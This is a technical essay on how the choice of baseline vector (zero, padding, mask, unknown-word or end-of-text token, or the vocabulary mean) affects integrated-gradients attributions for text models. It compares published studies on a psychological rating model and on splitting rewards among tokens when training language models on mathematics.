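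The table also shows that Adam moves the mean of the embeddings away from zero. At each training step, the correct token's output vector moves towards the final state $h$, and the others move away from it in proportion to the probabilities the model gave them. If the correct token had a probability of 0.5 and two others had 0.3 and 0.2, the moves under SGD would be $+0.5h$, $-0.3h$ and $-0.2h$. These cancel, so the mean doesn't change. Adam takes larger steps for rarer tokens. If it multiplies the three moves by 1, 2 and 3, they become $+0.5h$, $-0.6h$ and $-0.6h$, and the mean moves by a third of $-0.7h$. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that under Adam, the length of the mean vector was between 0.40 and 0.82 times the average embedding length.

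A large part of each word's vector may be common to all words. If $\mu$ is the mean vector, a word's linear score against a zero baseline is $w \cdot (e - \mu) + w \cdot \mu$. Suppose $w \cdot \mu$ is +0.1 stars. The mean vector then adds 0.1 stars to the score of every word, or 3 stars in total for a 30-word review, and a word that scores less than 0.1 stars below the average word will appear positive.

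This drift arises in the vectors that a model uses to predict words. The input embeddings share it if the model uses one table for both purposes, as is common. A regression model built on such a language model inherits the table, but one trained from scratch to output a single number has no word-prediction step, so this explanation doesn't apply to it. Centring the table wouldn't settle which vector is neutral, either. Yokoi and colleagues point out that an unweighted mean mostly reflects rare words, because most vocabulary entries are rare, and that it can lie far from the frequency-weighted mean.

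### A zero word vector inside a transformer

BERT and GPT-2 add a position vector $p_i$ to the word vector at position $i$ before the first attention layer, so a word vector of zeros still leaves $p_i$. A text made entirely of zero word vectors still encodes its length and the position of each vector.

Layer normalisation then enlarges whatever is left. It subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and adds a learned constant. For example, the tiny position vector $(0.02, -0.01, -0.01)$ has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.014, so the first two steps turn it into $(1.41, -0.71, -0.71)$. Multiplying the original vector by 100 would give the same result. Before the learned scale and constant, every normalised vector has practically the same length, so the "empty" token enters the next layer about as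 large as any real word.

A word replaced with zeros also takes a share of attention from the other words. Each token's share is proportional to the exponential of its match score, and a match score of 0 gives $e^0 = 1$. If two tokens have match scores of 0 and 1, the first still gets 27% of the attention and the second gets 73%.

Normalisation also affects the path that integrated gradients follows. In a model that adds no position vector, normalisation turns every point $\alpha e$ on the line from zero to the word's embedding $e$ into the same vector, except extremely close to zero. The first attention layer therefore receives the same input almost from the start of the path as it does at the end. With small position vectors, the change is more gradual but still concentrated near the baseline. This may contribute to the narrow gradient spikes that Makino and colleagues blamed for their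 integration errors.

In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models*, De Cao et al. (2020) reject zero masking because it assumes that the zero vector carries no information. They instead train a vector to replace as many tokens as possible while keeping the output nearly the same. Other candidate baselines are padding, mask and mean vectors.

### Hidden layers

Researchers also attribute a prediction to the activations inside a network, and they face the same problem of choosing an origin at every layer. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post defending integrated gradients for this purpose, notes that hidden layers have no obvious preferred axes and that zero only looks like a natural baseline. One difficulty is that an analyst can either leave a constant, or bias, in the model or count it as an activation that always equals 1. In the "quick" and "lazy" example, the zero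 baseline gave scores that sum to −0.2, because the constant of 0.5 was present in both the input and the baseline. If the constant counts as a feature and its baseline is also zero, it scores +0.5 and the total becomes +0.3.

Adding a bias also turns a zero vector at one point in a network into a nonzero vector at the next. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) shows this in the last stage of BERT and GPT-2, where normalisation adds a bias that carries information about word frequency. In BERT, the states before this stage are nearly perpendicular to the bias, with an average absolute cosine of 0.08. A zero vector just before the bias is added becomes one that shifts the predictions according to how common each word is.

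Using the average activation instead creates a mismatch between layers. Suppose a rectifier receives −1 half the time and +1 the other half. Its average input is 0 and its average output is 0.5, but it outputs 0 when its input is 0. An analyst who uses the average at each layer would therefore explain the output's difference from 0.5, while the scores for the input add up to the output's difference from 0. Using zero at each layer creates the same mismatch for a sigmoid, which outputs 0.5 when its input is 0. De Cao and colleagues learn a separate baseline for each layer, and Apollo Research concedes that it has no principled way to choose one.

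## Choosing one fixed baseline vector

Since no embedding is inherently neutral, an analyst has to choose a baseline vector and say what it represents. The simplest approach is to replace every word in every text with the same vector. The candidates are the zero vector, the average of the embedding table, and the vectors of special tokens, which are rows of the table that don't represent words. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, BERT's tokenizer has five special tokens, for padding, masking, unknown words, separators and classification. GPT-2 has only one, an end-of-text token.

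### The zero vector

The zero vector works as a baseline for any model because it doesn't have to be in the embedding table, but this also means that training gave it no meaning. Analysts still use it to represent "no input". For example, *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) used it with Phi-3, a left-to-right language model, to find which words led the model to classify a text as a test rather than real use. De Cao and colleagues saw no pattern in the scores that integrated gradients produced from a zero baseline, and suspected that the baseline was the cause.

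*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* measured how well such scores work. The researchers planted artificial words that determined the label in the training data, confirmed that the classifiers relied on them, and checked how many of these words each method ranked at the top. On BERT, integrated gradients from the zero vector found 44% of the planted words, averaged over nine tests. Gradient times input matched it to two decimal places in every test, so even 1,000 integration steps brought no improvement.

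Layer normalisation may be the reason. If it cancels any shrinking of a vector, the gradient at $\alpha x$ is $1/\alpha$ times the gradient at $x$. Averaging along the line from zero then multiplies every word's score by the same number, which doesn't change the ranking. On an older recurrent network, though, the zero vector found 88% of the planted words, compared with 84% for the unknown-word token and 82% for padding.

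Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) report in *Jacobian Scopes* that attention sinks in large language models also distort the gradients that integrated gradients adds up near the zero vector. Attention sinks are tokens, often the first in a text, that draw a large share of the attention whatever they contain. The effect varies between models. In a test on Llama-3.2 3B that removed the highest-scoring words, integrated gradients scored 0.69 and gradient times input scored 1.12, where higher is better. On a translation task with Gemma-3 4B, integrated gradients scored 1.34 and beat every other method.

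Even when an input has a true zero, the zero vector may not represent it. *Beyond Attention* (2026) explains a transformer that takes the abundance of each microbial species in a sample as input. Each token is the sum of a species vector and an abundance vector, so an all-zero baseline would remove the species along with its abundance. The paper keeps the species vector and replaces only the abundance vector with the one the network computes for zero abundance. The baseline then represents the same species at zero abundance, which isn't possible for words because they have no such quantity to set to zero.

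### The padding token

When a model processes several texts at once, padding tokens extend the shorter ones to a common length. *IMDB TorchText Interpret*, a tutorial for the attribution library Captum, calls padding one of the most common references, or baselines, for tokens. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) justifies this choice by arguing that padding appears regardless of a text's content or the desired output, so the model learns to treat it as uninformative.

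This argument is weak for transformers, which normally ignore padding. An attention mask, a list of ones and zeros, marks which positions the model should use. In an example from Hugging Face's *Glossary*, the mask for an eight-token sentence has eight ones followed by eleven zeros for the padding. A model that ignores padding can't learn what it means, so if an analyst builds a baseline out of padding and sets the mask to one, the model has to process a vector that it ignored throughout training.

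Researchers disagree about whether training changes the padding vector. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) calls it untrained and warns that it could lie close to a word with a specific meaning. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) suggests that pretraining or fine-tuning may update it. Both could be right, because the attention mask prevents updates to the padding row through its use as an input, but a model that uses the same table to predict words adjusts every row, including the padding row, at each training prediction. These updates make the model less likely to predict padding, but they don't train it to process padding as an input.

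Software defaults can also mislead. According to an answer on GitHub, Captum's default baseline is zero, which for BERT effectively means padding, because padding has the ID 0 in BERT's vocabulary. If the analyst passes in embeddings instead of token IDs, the default is the zero vector. For one of its methods, *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) used a baseline of all-zero token IDs. In GPT-2's vocabulary, ID 0 is an exclamation mark, so using this baseline would mean comparing a review with a row of exclamation marks.

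### The mask token

During pretraining, BERT and RoBERTa learned to predict words that a mask token had replaced. The token therefore represents an unknown word rather than the absence of a word. In "I would ___ recommend this hotel, stay away", the context suggests "never" or "not". If the model partly restores the missing word, "not" will get a smaller attribution score, because the score measures only what the word adds to its context.

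Enguehard and Sinha Roy and Kundu both prefer mask to padding. They argue that the mask token has stood in for words of every kind, so it shouldn't favour any particular word. Sinha Roy and Kundu also measured a model's output for baselines made entirely of one token:

| Tokens in the baseline | Output for padding | Output for mask | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.36 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
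| 25 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 0.07 | 1.05 |

They favour mask because its output is close to zero for longer texts. Zero may not be the right target for a regression model, but length matters with either token. Suppose two texts both have an output of 0.30, one with 10 tokens and the other with 100. Against mask baselines of the same lengths, the first text's scores sum to −0.18 and the second's to +0.23, and this difference in sign comes entirely from the baselines.

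Enguehard compared the two tokens on models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. One test, comprehensiveness, takes away the 20% of words with the highest scores and measures how far the prediction falls. Integrated gradients did much better with mask:

| Model | Padding baseline | Mask baseline |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.251 | 0.445 |
| RoBERTa | 0.227 | 0.405 |
| BERT | 0.235 | 0.345 |

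A second test, log-odds, shows an even larger advantage for mask but is harder to trust. Gradient times input doesn't use a baseline token, yet its log-odds result for BERT was −0.263 in the mask comparison and −0.454 in the padding comparison, so something in the test must have changed, perhaps the token that replaces the words. Sinha Roy and Kundu report better scores with mask, but their method also uses a different path, so the improvement may not come from the token. The planted-word tests support mask more directly. On BERT, integrated gradients found 65% of the words with mask, 44% with the zero vector and 36% with padding.

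A text made entirely of mask tokens is still an unusual input. Madsen and colleagues note that pretraining usually masks only 12% or 15% of tokens, and that fine-tuning is likely to erase what a model learned about the mask token. They tested RoBERTa classifiers on fully masked texts, which contain no information except their length. After ordinary fine-tuning, the classifiers did worse than always guessing the most common class, a standard that a sensible classifier should at least match.

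Their remedy is to mask tokens during fine-tuning. They left half of each batch intact and masked a random share of the tokens, from 0 to 100%, in the other half. The resulting classifiers passed the test and were as accurate as before on normal texts, although training took about twice as long. A similar check for regression would be whether the model's squared error on fully masked texts is no larger than the squared error from always predicting the mean outcome. If a finished model fails this check, masked fine-tuning can't fix the explanation of that model, because it produces a different one.

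*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* applies the same idea to pretraining. Its model, Steerling-8B, was trained to generate text by restoring masked text, with anywhere from none to all of a block masked. The paper argues that the model's mask token therefore means "no information at this position". Ordinary left-to-right models have no such vector because they learn to predict the next token from intact text. Zero vectors and padding are off-distribution inputs for them. This is a serious problem for explaining reward models, because most of them start from a left-to-right language model.

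The paper's argument seems right about the mask token, but it also says that the path from mask to word runs through states the model trained on. The model trained only on the two ends of that path, because the vectors between them, such as the one halfway between the mask token and "superb", don't belong to any token.

### Unknown-word and end-of-text tokens

The unknown-word token replaces words that the tokenizer can't represent. Its vector reflects whatever it replaced in training, such as odd symbols or foreign names, and these may carry information. For example, if reviews with many strange symbols tend to have low ratings, a baseline of unknown-word tokens could have a low predicted rating.

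One advantage of the unknown-word token over mask is that it can appear in the fine-tuning data. The researchers who planted artificial words also tested LIME, a method that hides random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. On BERT, LIME found 83% of the planted words when it replaced hidden words with the unknown-word token and 78% when it used mask. On one of the nine tests, the scores were 88% and 62%. The researchers suggest that mask did worse because fine-tuning doesn't use it. But tokenizers that split rare words into pieces seldom need an unknown-word token, and GPT-2's tokenizer never does because it can represent any text as bytes.

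Left-to-right models usually have an end-of-text token, which separates documents in the training data. Its vector is well trained, but the token marks the start of a new document, so a baseline of 100 such tokens represents 100 empty documents in a row, an unusual input. The token can also act as an attention sink, so Liu and colleagues avoid start-of-text and end-of-text tokens when they replace words.

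Using the padding token as the baseline can mean using the end-of-text token. Llama and Gemma have separate padding tokens, but Qwen uses the same token for padding and end of text. GPT-2 has no padding token, so programmers commonly use its end-of-text token for padding. Enguehard recommends a padding baseline for GPT-2, which has no mask token, but an analyst who follows this advice will probably be using the end-of-text token. Sinha Roy and Kundu recommend either padding or the zero vector for models without a mask token.

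### The vocabulary mean

The average of all $|V|$ rows of the embedding table needs no special token:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} e_v.$$

The mean vocabulary embedding $\mu$ represents an average token. In a linear model with the same weights at every position, a word's score against $\mu$ is positive if the word raises the prediction more than the average vocabulary entry does. Unlike the zero vector, the mean moves with the embeddings when the origin shifts.

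*Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) gives some indirect evidence for using the vocabulary mean as the baseline. The researchers continued training language models with some tokens hidden. Gradients often exploded when the zero vector replaced the hidden tokens, but training stayed stable with the vocabulary mean. Although the experiment didn't involve attribution, integrated gradients also depends on well-behaved gradients near its baseline.

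However, the mean may be close to zero. In the models that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained with Coupled Adam, it is practically the zero vector, so it has the same problems with normalisation. The mean also doesn't belong to any token, and in a nonlinear model the output for an average vector can differ from the average output over all tokens.

### Replacing one word at a time

All these baselines replace every word at once, so the path to the text runs through many sentences of half-formed words. Enguehard objects that the meaning of these intermediate sentences may be unclear or very different from that of the original. Sequential Integrated Gradients keeps the other words fixed and moves only one. Let $\bar{x}^{(i)}$ be the text with word $i$ replaced by the baseline vector $b$. The word's score, before any rescaling, is

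$$\phi_i = (e_i - b)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{e_i} f\big(\bar{x}^{(i)} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}^{(i)})\big)\,d\alpha.$$

The analyst repeats this for every word, with a new baseline text each time. For "not good", where $f = g(1 - 2n)$, the calculation is:

| Word | Baseline text | Average slope | Score | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | "not" | −1 | −1 | from 0 to −1 |
| not | "good" | −2 | −2 | from +1 to −1 |

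Each score equals the change in output from that word's own baseline text, so these are the phrase's substitution scores. They sum to −3 instead of −1 because each score includes the whole interaction between the words. For BERT on film reviews, Enguehard reports a gap of 4.82 between the sum of the scores and the output difference, compared with 0.304 for integrated gradients with the same 50 steps. More steps can't close the larger gap, because it isn't an integration error.

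The integral for one word matches its substitution score in any phrase, because completeness makes the integral equal the change in output when that word is replaced. An analyst who wants one number per word can therefore skip the gradients and compute the substitution scores directly. The integral only adds a breakdown of each score by embedding coordinate, which readers rarely need. It is also slow to compute. Enguehard needed about five days on one graphics processor to explain 2,000 long reviews with BERT.

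In Enguehard's tests, the method depended less on the baseline token than integrated gradients did. For BERT on the shorter reviews, its comprehensiveness was 0.392 with the mask token and 0.393 with the padding token. This makes sense because only one position holds an unusual vector and the rest of the text stays intact. The exception was RoBERTa on long reviews, where the method scored 0.404 with the mask token and 0.291 with the padding token. The tests work by removing words, so they favour any method that scores words the same way.

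Enguehard also divides the scores by their norm. For "not good", this turns −1 and −2 into −0.45 and −0.89. In a regression model, this division would remove the scores' units, so the analyst should leave it out.

### Building the rest of the baseline

BERT's input begins with a classification token, and many models built on BERT compute their prediction from that position. If the baseline replaces this token, the token receives a part of the total score that no reader can interpret. Tokens that are identical in the input and the baseline score zero, so Captum's *Bert SQUAD Interpret*, a tutorial on question answering, replaces the words with padding but keeps the classification and separator tokens in its baseline.

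The baseline should also keep any fixed instructions. In the Phi-3 study, the researchers instructed the model to answer "Evaluation" or "Deployment" and set the gradients of the instruction tokens to zero so that only the text got scores. If the baseline replaces those instructions with zeros, the remaining scores no longer add up to the difference in output, and the baseline prompt contains no question for the model to answer.

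Left-to-right regression models usually read the prediction at the last token. Some programs find that token by searching for the last one that isn't padding, so they may read the wrong position with a padding baseline. The analyst should check which position the code uses.

The baseline should have as many tokens as the text. SHAP's *Explaining a Question Answering Transformers Model*, a guide to software for Shapley values, recommends keeping the number of tokens the same when hiding text, because the output depends on length. *XU-RS*, which uses other prompts as baselines, truncates longer ones and pads shorter ones. Matching the length also removes its effect from the scores. If a model gives long reviews higher ratings, it raises the baseline's rating by the same amount, so the scores don't measure how much of the review's rating came from length.

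Integrated gradients should use the input's attention mask along the whole path. If the mask marked the words as padding, the model would ignore them at every step, so their gradients and scores would be zero. *XU-RS* changes only the embeddings and keeps the original prompt's mask and positions, including when it computes the baseline's output. An analyst who ran the baseline separately with a mask of zeros could get a different output and mistake the difference for an integration error.

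Before using a baseline, the analyst should measure its output at several lengths, such as 10, 50 and 200 tokens, and compare it with the intended reference value. Suppose the intended value is the mean rating of 3.50 stars, but the model predicts 2.10 for 100 mask tokens. The scores for every 100-token review will then sum to 1.40 stars more than intended, and a review with a predicted rating of 3.00 will have a positive total despite being below average. Even if the baseline's output matches the intended value, another baseline with the same output could reverse the signs of some scores, as in the auction.

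### The candidates side by side

| Baseline | Where the vector comes from | What it stands for | Which models have it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | No training | No input | All | Arbitrary location, and normalisation enlarges it |
| Padding token | Filler, with little or no training as an input | Unused space | BERT, Llama, Gemma; Qwen shares it with end of text | Off-distribution when the model has to read it |
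| Mask token | Training to fill in hidden words | An unspecified word, or no information if training masked whole blocks | BERT, RoBERTa, Steerling-8B | Often off-distribution when it fills a whole text |
| Unknown-word token | Training on text the tokenizer can't represent | An unfamiliar word | BERT and some older models | Rare in training, and may carry information |
| End-of-text token | Training as a boundary between documents | The start of a new document | GPT-2, Qwen and most other left-to-right models | Unnatural when repeated, and can be an attention sink |
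| Vocabulary mean | Average of the trained table | An average token | All models with an embedding table | Belongs to no token, and can be close to zero |

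## Two studies that compared baselines on text-scoring models

Two research groups have compared several baseline vectors on models that score texts. One group, which was explaining a psychological rating of short texts, preferred the zero vector. The other, which used attribution scores as rewards for training language models to solve mathematics problems, got better results with the padding token.

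### Rating goal-directed language

Aghababaei and colleagues studied BERTAgent, a version of RoBERTa that rates how much agency a text expresses. In its documentation, "Striving to achieve my goals" gets 0.73, "hardly working individual" gets −0.57, and a remark about a car that runs on leaded petrol gets −0.03. A rating of zero therefore means that the text expresses neither agency nor a lack of it. BERTAgent's source code returns the network's final output without applying a sigmoid, so ratings can be negative.

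The researchers drew texts from four collections, with roughly equal numbers at each length:

| Collection | Sample | Length in tokens | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| #covid19 | 1,600 tweets | 25–64 | Popular tweets from early in the pandemic |
| IMDB | 1,500 sentences | 1–49 | Film reviews |
| Slurs | 1,335 sentences | 5–40 | Women's real or fictitious accounts of verbal aggression |
| Snippets | 300 tweets | 2–14 | Very short, emotional tweets |

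They ran integrated gradients with 300 steps from four baselines, which filled the word positions with the zero vector, the mask token, the padding token or the mean of RoBERTa's embedding table. Every baseline kept the classification and separator tokens, so their attributions were zero.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency for regression

Comprehensiveness, the test Enguehard used on classifiers, measures how far the prediction falls without the top-scoring words. Sufficiency measures how far it falls when only those words remain. BERTAgent has no predicted class, and a word can matter by raising or lowering the rating. Aghababaei and colleagues therefore ranked words by absolute score and measured the absolute change in output:

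$$C_f(x) = \big|F(x) - F(x^c_f)\big|, \qquad S_f(x) = \big|F(x) - F(x^s_f)\big|.$$

Here $F$ is the model, $x^c_f$ is the text without the top fraction $f$ of its words, and $x^s_f$ is the text with only those words. A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Aghababaei's thesis computes both for values of $f$ from 10% to 85% and averages them over the texts.

Under these definitions, comprehensiveness can fall as more words are deleted from a text with mixed evidence, even when the scores are exactly right. Suppose a linear model gives an empty text a rating of 0, and a text's three words score +0.6, −0.5 and +0.2, for a rating of 0.3. Deleting the word with the largest absolute score lowers the rating to −0.3, a change of 0.6. Deleting the top two leaves a rating of 0.2, a change of only 0.1, because the second deletion offsets most of the first.

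The signs of the scores also have no effect on the result. If a faulty program multiplied every score by −1, the ranking by absolute score would stay the same, so the test would delete the same words and give the same comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

The thesis's code removes words instead of replacing them with a filler token. This makes the comparison fairer, because a filler could favour the baseline that uses the same vector. But when the code computes sufficiency, it almost always removes the classification token along with the low-scoring words, because that token always scores zero. BERTAgent computes its rating from the first position, which then holds an ordinary word. This affects all four baselines, so it may not change their order much, but it makes the sufficiency values hard to interpret.

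### Why the Padua study chose zero

The four baselines performed similarly in the deletion tests. Mask was consistently the worst, with lower comprehensiveness and, for small fractions of words, higher sufficiency. Aghababaei and colleagues report that the difference was statistically significant. The other three were practically equivalent. The researchers also compared the model's output at each baseline and the relative approximation error:

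| Baseline | Deletion tests | Output at the baseline | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | Joint best | Closest to zero at most lengths | Slightly higher than mask |
| Mask token | Worst | Nearly constant, but further from zero than the zero vector's | Lowest |
| Padding token | Joint best | Peaks for short texts, then levels off at a high value for long ones | Higher |
| Vocabulary mean | Joint best | Similar to padding, but highest for long texts | Higher |

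The low error for mask shows that an accurate integral doesn't guarantee a useful ranking of words. The gradients can add up to the right total even along a path that gives little information about which words matter. Mask's relative error may be lower partly because its denominator is larger, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the vocabulary mean had the highest outputs for long texts and still had large errors.

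The zero baseline tied with two others in the deletion tests and came second on approximation error. Its main advantage was an output closer to zero than the other baselines gave, except between 10 and 20 tokens, where padding and the mean came closer. Aghababaei and colleagues wanted an output near zero so that the scores would add up to the rating itself.

Preferring the baseline whose output is closest to zero is reasonable for BERTAgent, because zero is the neutral point of its scale. But this preference concerns how easily people can read the scores, not whether each score is right. BERTAgent's code has a setting that adds a constant to every rating. Changing that constant could make a different baseline's output the closest to zero without changing any attribution score. An analyst who preferred another baseline could report its output alongside the scores.

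The poor result for mask contradicts Enguehard's experiments, in which mask beat padding by a wide margin on RoBERTa. Enguehard explained classifiers, whereas BERTAgent is a regressor, and the tests may have handled the missing words differently. Padding did as well as any other vector in the deletion tests, even though a baseline made of padding should be very unfamiliar to BERTAgent, because its code pads every text to 128 tokens and makes the model ignore the padding. Neither study explains why the two baselines rank differently, so an analyst shouldn't assume that mask is better or worse for a new model.

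### Comparison with other methods

Aghababaei and colleagues then compared integrated gradients from the zero vector with DeepLIFT, Sequential Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP, which combines gradients with Shapley values. DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP did worst on all four collections but were the fastest, each taking about 0.05 seconds per short text. Integrated gradients took 0.45 seconds and Sequential Integrated Gradients took 4.66.

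According to the thesis, the sequential method had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency overall and gave the most faithful attributions. In the paper's account, however, the expected improvement occurred only in comprehensiveness on the snippets. The paper's account is more convincing because, in both documents' results by length, the method has an advantage only on texts of up to about 10 tokens. The comparison on the three collections of longer texts was not quite equal, since the sequential method used only 50 steps there and ordinary integrated gradients used 300.

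### What the psychologists saw

Before displaying the scores, the researchers processed them for readability. In the sentence "This person is far from being lazy!", which BERTAgent rates positively, "person" and "lazy" had negative scores. The researchers set both to zero in the display because their signs opposed the sentence's overall rating. They also scaled the largest score to match the rating and hid scores below the average.

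The thesis's code makes a further adjustment before it removes the opposing scores. It adds the same amount to every word's score so that the scores add up to the rating, even if the baseline's output isn't zero. Suppose a four-word text has a rating of 0.60 and the baseline's output is 0.20. The scores should then sum to 0.40, so the code adds 0.05 to each:

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Sum |
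|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution score | +0.50 | +0.05 | −0.03 | −0.12 | +0.40 |
| After adding 0.05 | +0.55 | +0.10 | +0.02 | −0.07 | +0.60 |
| After removing negative scores | +0.55 | +0.10 | +0.02 | 0 | +0.67 |
| After rescaling | +0.60 | +0.11 | +0.02 | 0 | +0.73 |

The third word lowered the rating relative to the baseline, but the display would show it as raising the rating. Its sign changed because of arithmetic unrelated to the word. The final scores also add up to more than the rating. The adjustment is the equal-share correction that did very badly in the tests by Letzgus and colleagues, applied in the opposite direction. A baseline with an output near zero keeps the adjustment small, which is a practical reason to choose the zero vector with this code.

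Three psychologists then evaluated the explanations for 178 texts. The researchers had started with 200 texts that had ratings of at least 0.2 in either direction, and excluded 22 because at least one psychologist thought BERTAgent had given the text the wrong sign. For each remaining text, the psychologists judged how much of the agentic language the explanation had found and how much it had highlighted by mistake, on a four-point scale from "none" to "all".

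Most texts got high marks for finding the right words, but false alarms occurred in 20% of them. The explanations were better for short texts and for ratings far from zero. Agreement between the psychologists varied a lot. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

| Pair of psychologists | Correctly highlighted words | False alarms |
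|---|---|---|
| B and C | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| A and C | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| A and B | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Psychologist A evidently applied a different standard, so the false-alarm rate depends partly on who did the judging.

The psychologists saw only explanations from the zero baseline, so their judgments can't show whether another baseline would have been better. They also saw no words with opposing signs, because the display removed them. An explanation that wrongly gave "lazy" a negative score would have looked the same as one that correctly gave it a score of zero.

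A second check used 802 texts written to persuade people to take action, in which writers and readers highlighted the most effective passages. Even short highlights contained more than 40% of the agency in the highest-scoring selection of the same length, well above the amount in random selections. This suggests that integrated gradients finds words people consider important, but the researchers had again set all opposing scores to zero, which affects this check too.

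### Splitting a reward among tokens

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, used signed attribution to train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to each problem and training makes the better ones more likely. The simplest reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong. Every token in an answer then gets the same credit, including those in a faulty step that did not change the final answer.

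A process reward model gives more detailed feedback. It is a regression model that reads a solution and scores each step of the reasoning. A step can still contain hundreds of tokens, so Wu and colleagues devised Process-to-Token, a method for dividing the step's score among them. It first computes each token's influence $I_i$ on the score:

$$I_i = R(E) - R(E_{i \leftarrow \varnothing}) \approx \nabla_{e_i} R(E) \cdot (e_i - e_\varnothing).$$

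$R$ is the reward model, $E$ is the sequence of embeddings up to the end of the step, and $e_\varnothing$ is the baseline vector, which the paper calls the null token. The exact version is the substitution score, and the method uses a first-order estimate of it that takes less compute.

The influences then determine how much each token's reward differs from the step's reward $R_s$:

$$r_i = R_s + \eta\,w_i R_s, \qquad w_i = \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|}.$$

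With the default $\eta = 0.5$, every token gets the step's full reward, and the tokens share an extra half of it in proportion to their absolute influence. Training adds these token rewards to the usual credit based on whether the final answer is correct.

Wu and colleagues compared null tokens by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics, and averaging its accuracy over seven benchmarks:

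| Vector or reward used | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Padding token | 53.8% |
| Vocabulary mean | 52.5% |
| Zero vector | 51.4% |
| End-of-turn token | 50.3% |
| Step reward without redistribution | 50.6% |
| Final-answer reward only | 48.0% |

Redistribution with the padding token raised accuracy by 3.2 points over the step rewards alone. With the zero vector it added only 0.8, and with the end-of-turn token it did slightly worse than no redistribution. The choice of null token therefore changed accuracy by up to 3.5 points, almost as much as the choice among three reward models, which changed it by 3.8. Varying $\eta$ between 0.25 and 1 changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points. The accuracies have no error ranges, so the smaller gaps may be partly due to chance.

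According to Wu and colleagues, the end-of-turn token did poorly because it marks a completed response. That matters to a model that judges responses, so inserting the token adds information instead of removing it. They suggest that the zero vector and the mean did worse than padding because neither appeared as an input during the reward model's training. The padding token, which also marks the end of a document in Qwen models, is a real token that almost never occurs within a solution. In an earlier conference version, Wu and colleagues argued that padding is meaningless by design and that models ignore it. The later argument is better, because the reward model does process the padding token when that token replaces a word.

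### Magnitudes did better than signs

The sign of $I_i$ indicates whether a token raised or lowered the step's score, so it seems natural to reward the first kind of token and penalise the second. Wu and colleagues tested this with a signed rule:

$$r_i = R_s + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}(I_i)\,w_i\,|R_s|.$$

It reached an accuracy of 52.6%, compared with 53.8% for the rule that uses magnitudes. Suppose a good step has a reward of 0.8 and contains three tokens:

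| Token | Influence | Reward by magnitude | Signed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.6 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| B | +0.1 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| C | −0.3 | 0.92 | 0.68 |

The magnitude rule gives token C more reward than token B, although C lowered the step's score and B raised it. Surprisingly, this rule works better. One possible reason is that the two rules give out different totals. The magnitude rule always adds half of the step's reward, which is 0.40 here. The signed rule adds 0.16 in this step, and the amount varies with the balance of positive and negative influence. Wu and colleagues suspect that this imbalance explains the signed rule's worse results, but the experiment doesn't separate it from the possibility that many of the signs are wrong.

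The conference version describes a third rule, which gives each token a share proportional to $e^{I_i}$. This rule depends on the signed order of the influences, so in a bad step, the token that did most to raise the step's score oddly gets the largest share of the negative reward.

However, this rule is less sensitive to the baseline. In the earlier linear example with "quick" and "lazy", changing the baseline added the same amount to both scores. Such a shift doesn't affect exponential shares, but it can change magnitude shares completely:

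| Baseline vector | "quick" | "lazy" | Share of "quick" by magnitude | Share of "quick" by exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | +0.4 | −0.6 | 40% | 73% |
| (0.7, 0.1) | −0.2 | −1.2 | 14% | 73% |
| (−0.2, 0.6) | +1.2 | +0.2 | 86% | 73% |

A reward model isn't linear, so the exponential shares would change too. The example still shows why the null token can matter so much when the rule uses magnitudes.

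It is not certain which rule produced the main results. The two versions of the paper describe different formulas and, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, different weights for the token rewards. Yet they report identical accuracies for this model on all five benchmarks that appear in both tables. The later version may correct the description of the method without reporting new training runs.

### Neither study counted sign changes

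Aghababaei and colleagues had scores from four baselines for the same texts, but they did not report how many words changed sign between baselines. Similar results in the deletion tests don't imply that few did. In the example above, "lazy" has the larger absolute score under the first two baselines. A test that deletes the top word would delete "lazy" both times and find the same change in output, even though the score for "quick" changes from positive to negative.

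Process-to-Token can also hide sign changes. If a word's influence is +0.2 with one null token and −0.2 with another, its magnitude is the same, so every token would get the same reward if the other influences didn't change. Wu and colleagues compared null tokens only with the magnitude rule, and judged them by the trained model's accuracy. A better null token may have given more accurate signs, or it may have improved only the magnitudes. Wu and colleagues leave better use of the sign to future work.

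### Why the studies disagree about the zero vector

The disagreement is partly about what a baseline is for. The Padua study preferred zero because of the model's output for a text made entirely of zero vectors. Process-to-Token does not use this output, since it replaces one token at a time and rescales the influences into shares. Zero was no better than padding in the deletion tests, which come closer to measuring what matters for Process-to-Token.

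"Padding" also refers to quite different vectors in the two models. RoBERTa has a separate padding token that it normally ignores, whereas Qwen pads with its end-of-text token, which appears much more often in training. The good result for padding in the second study is therefore weak evidence that padding would work well for a model with a separate padding token.

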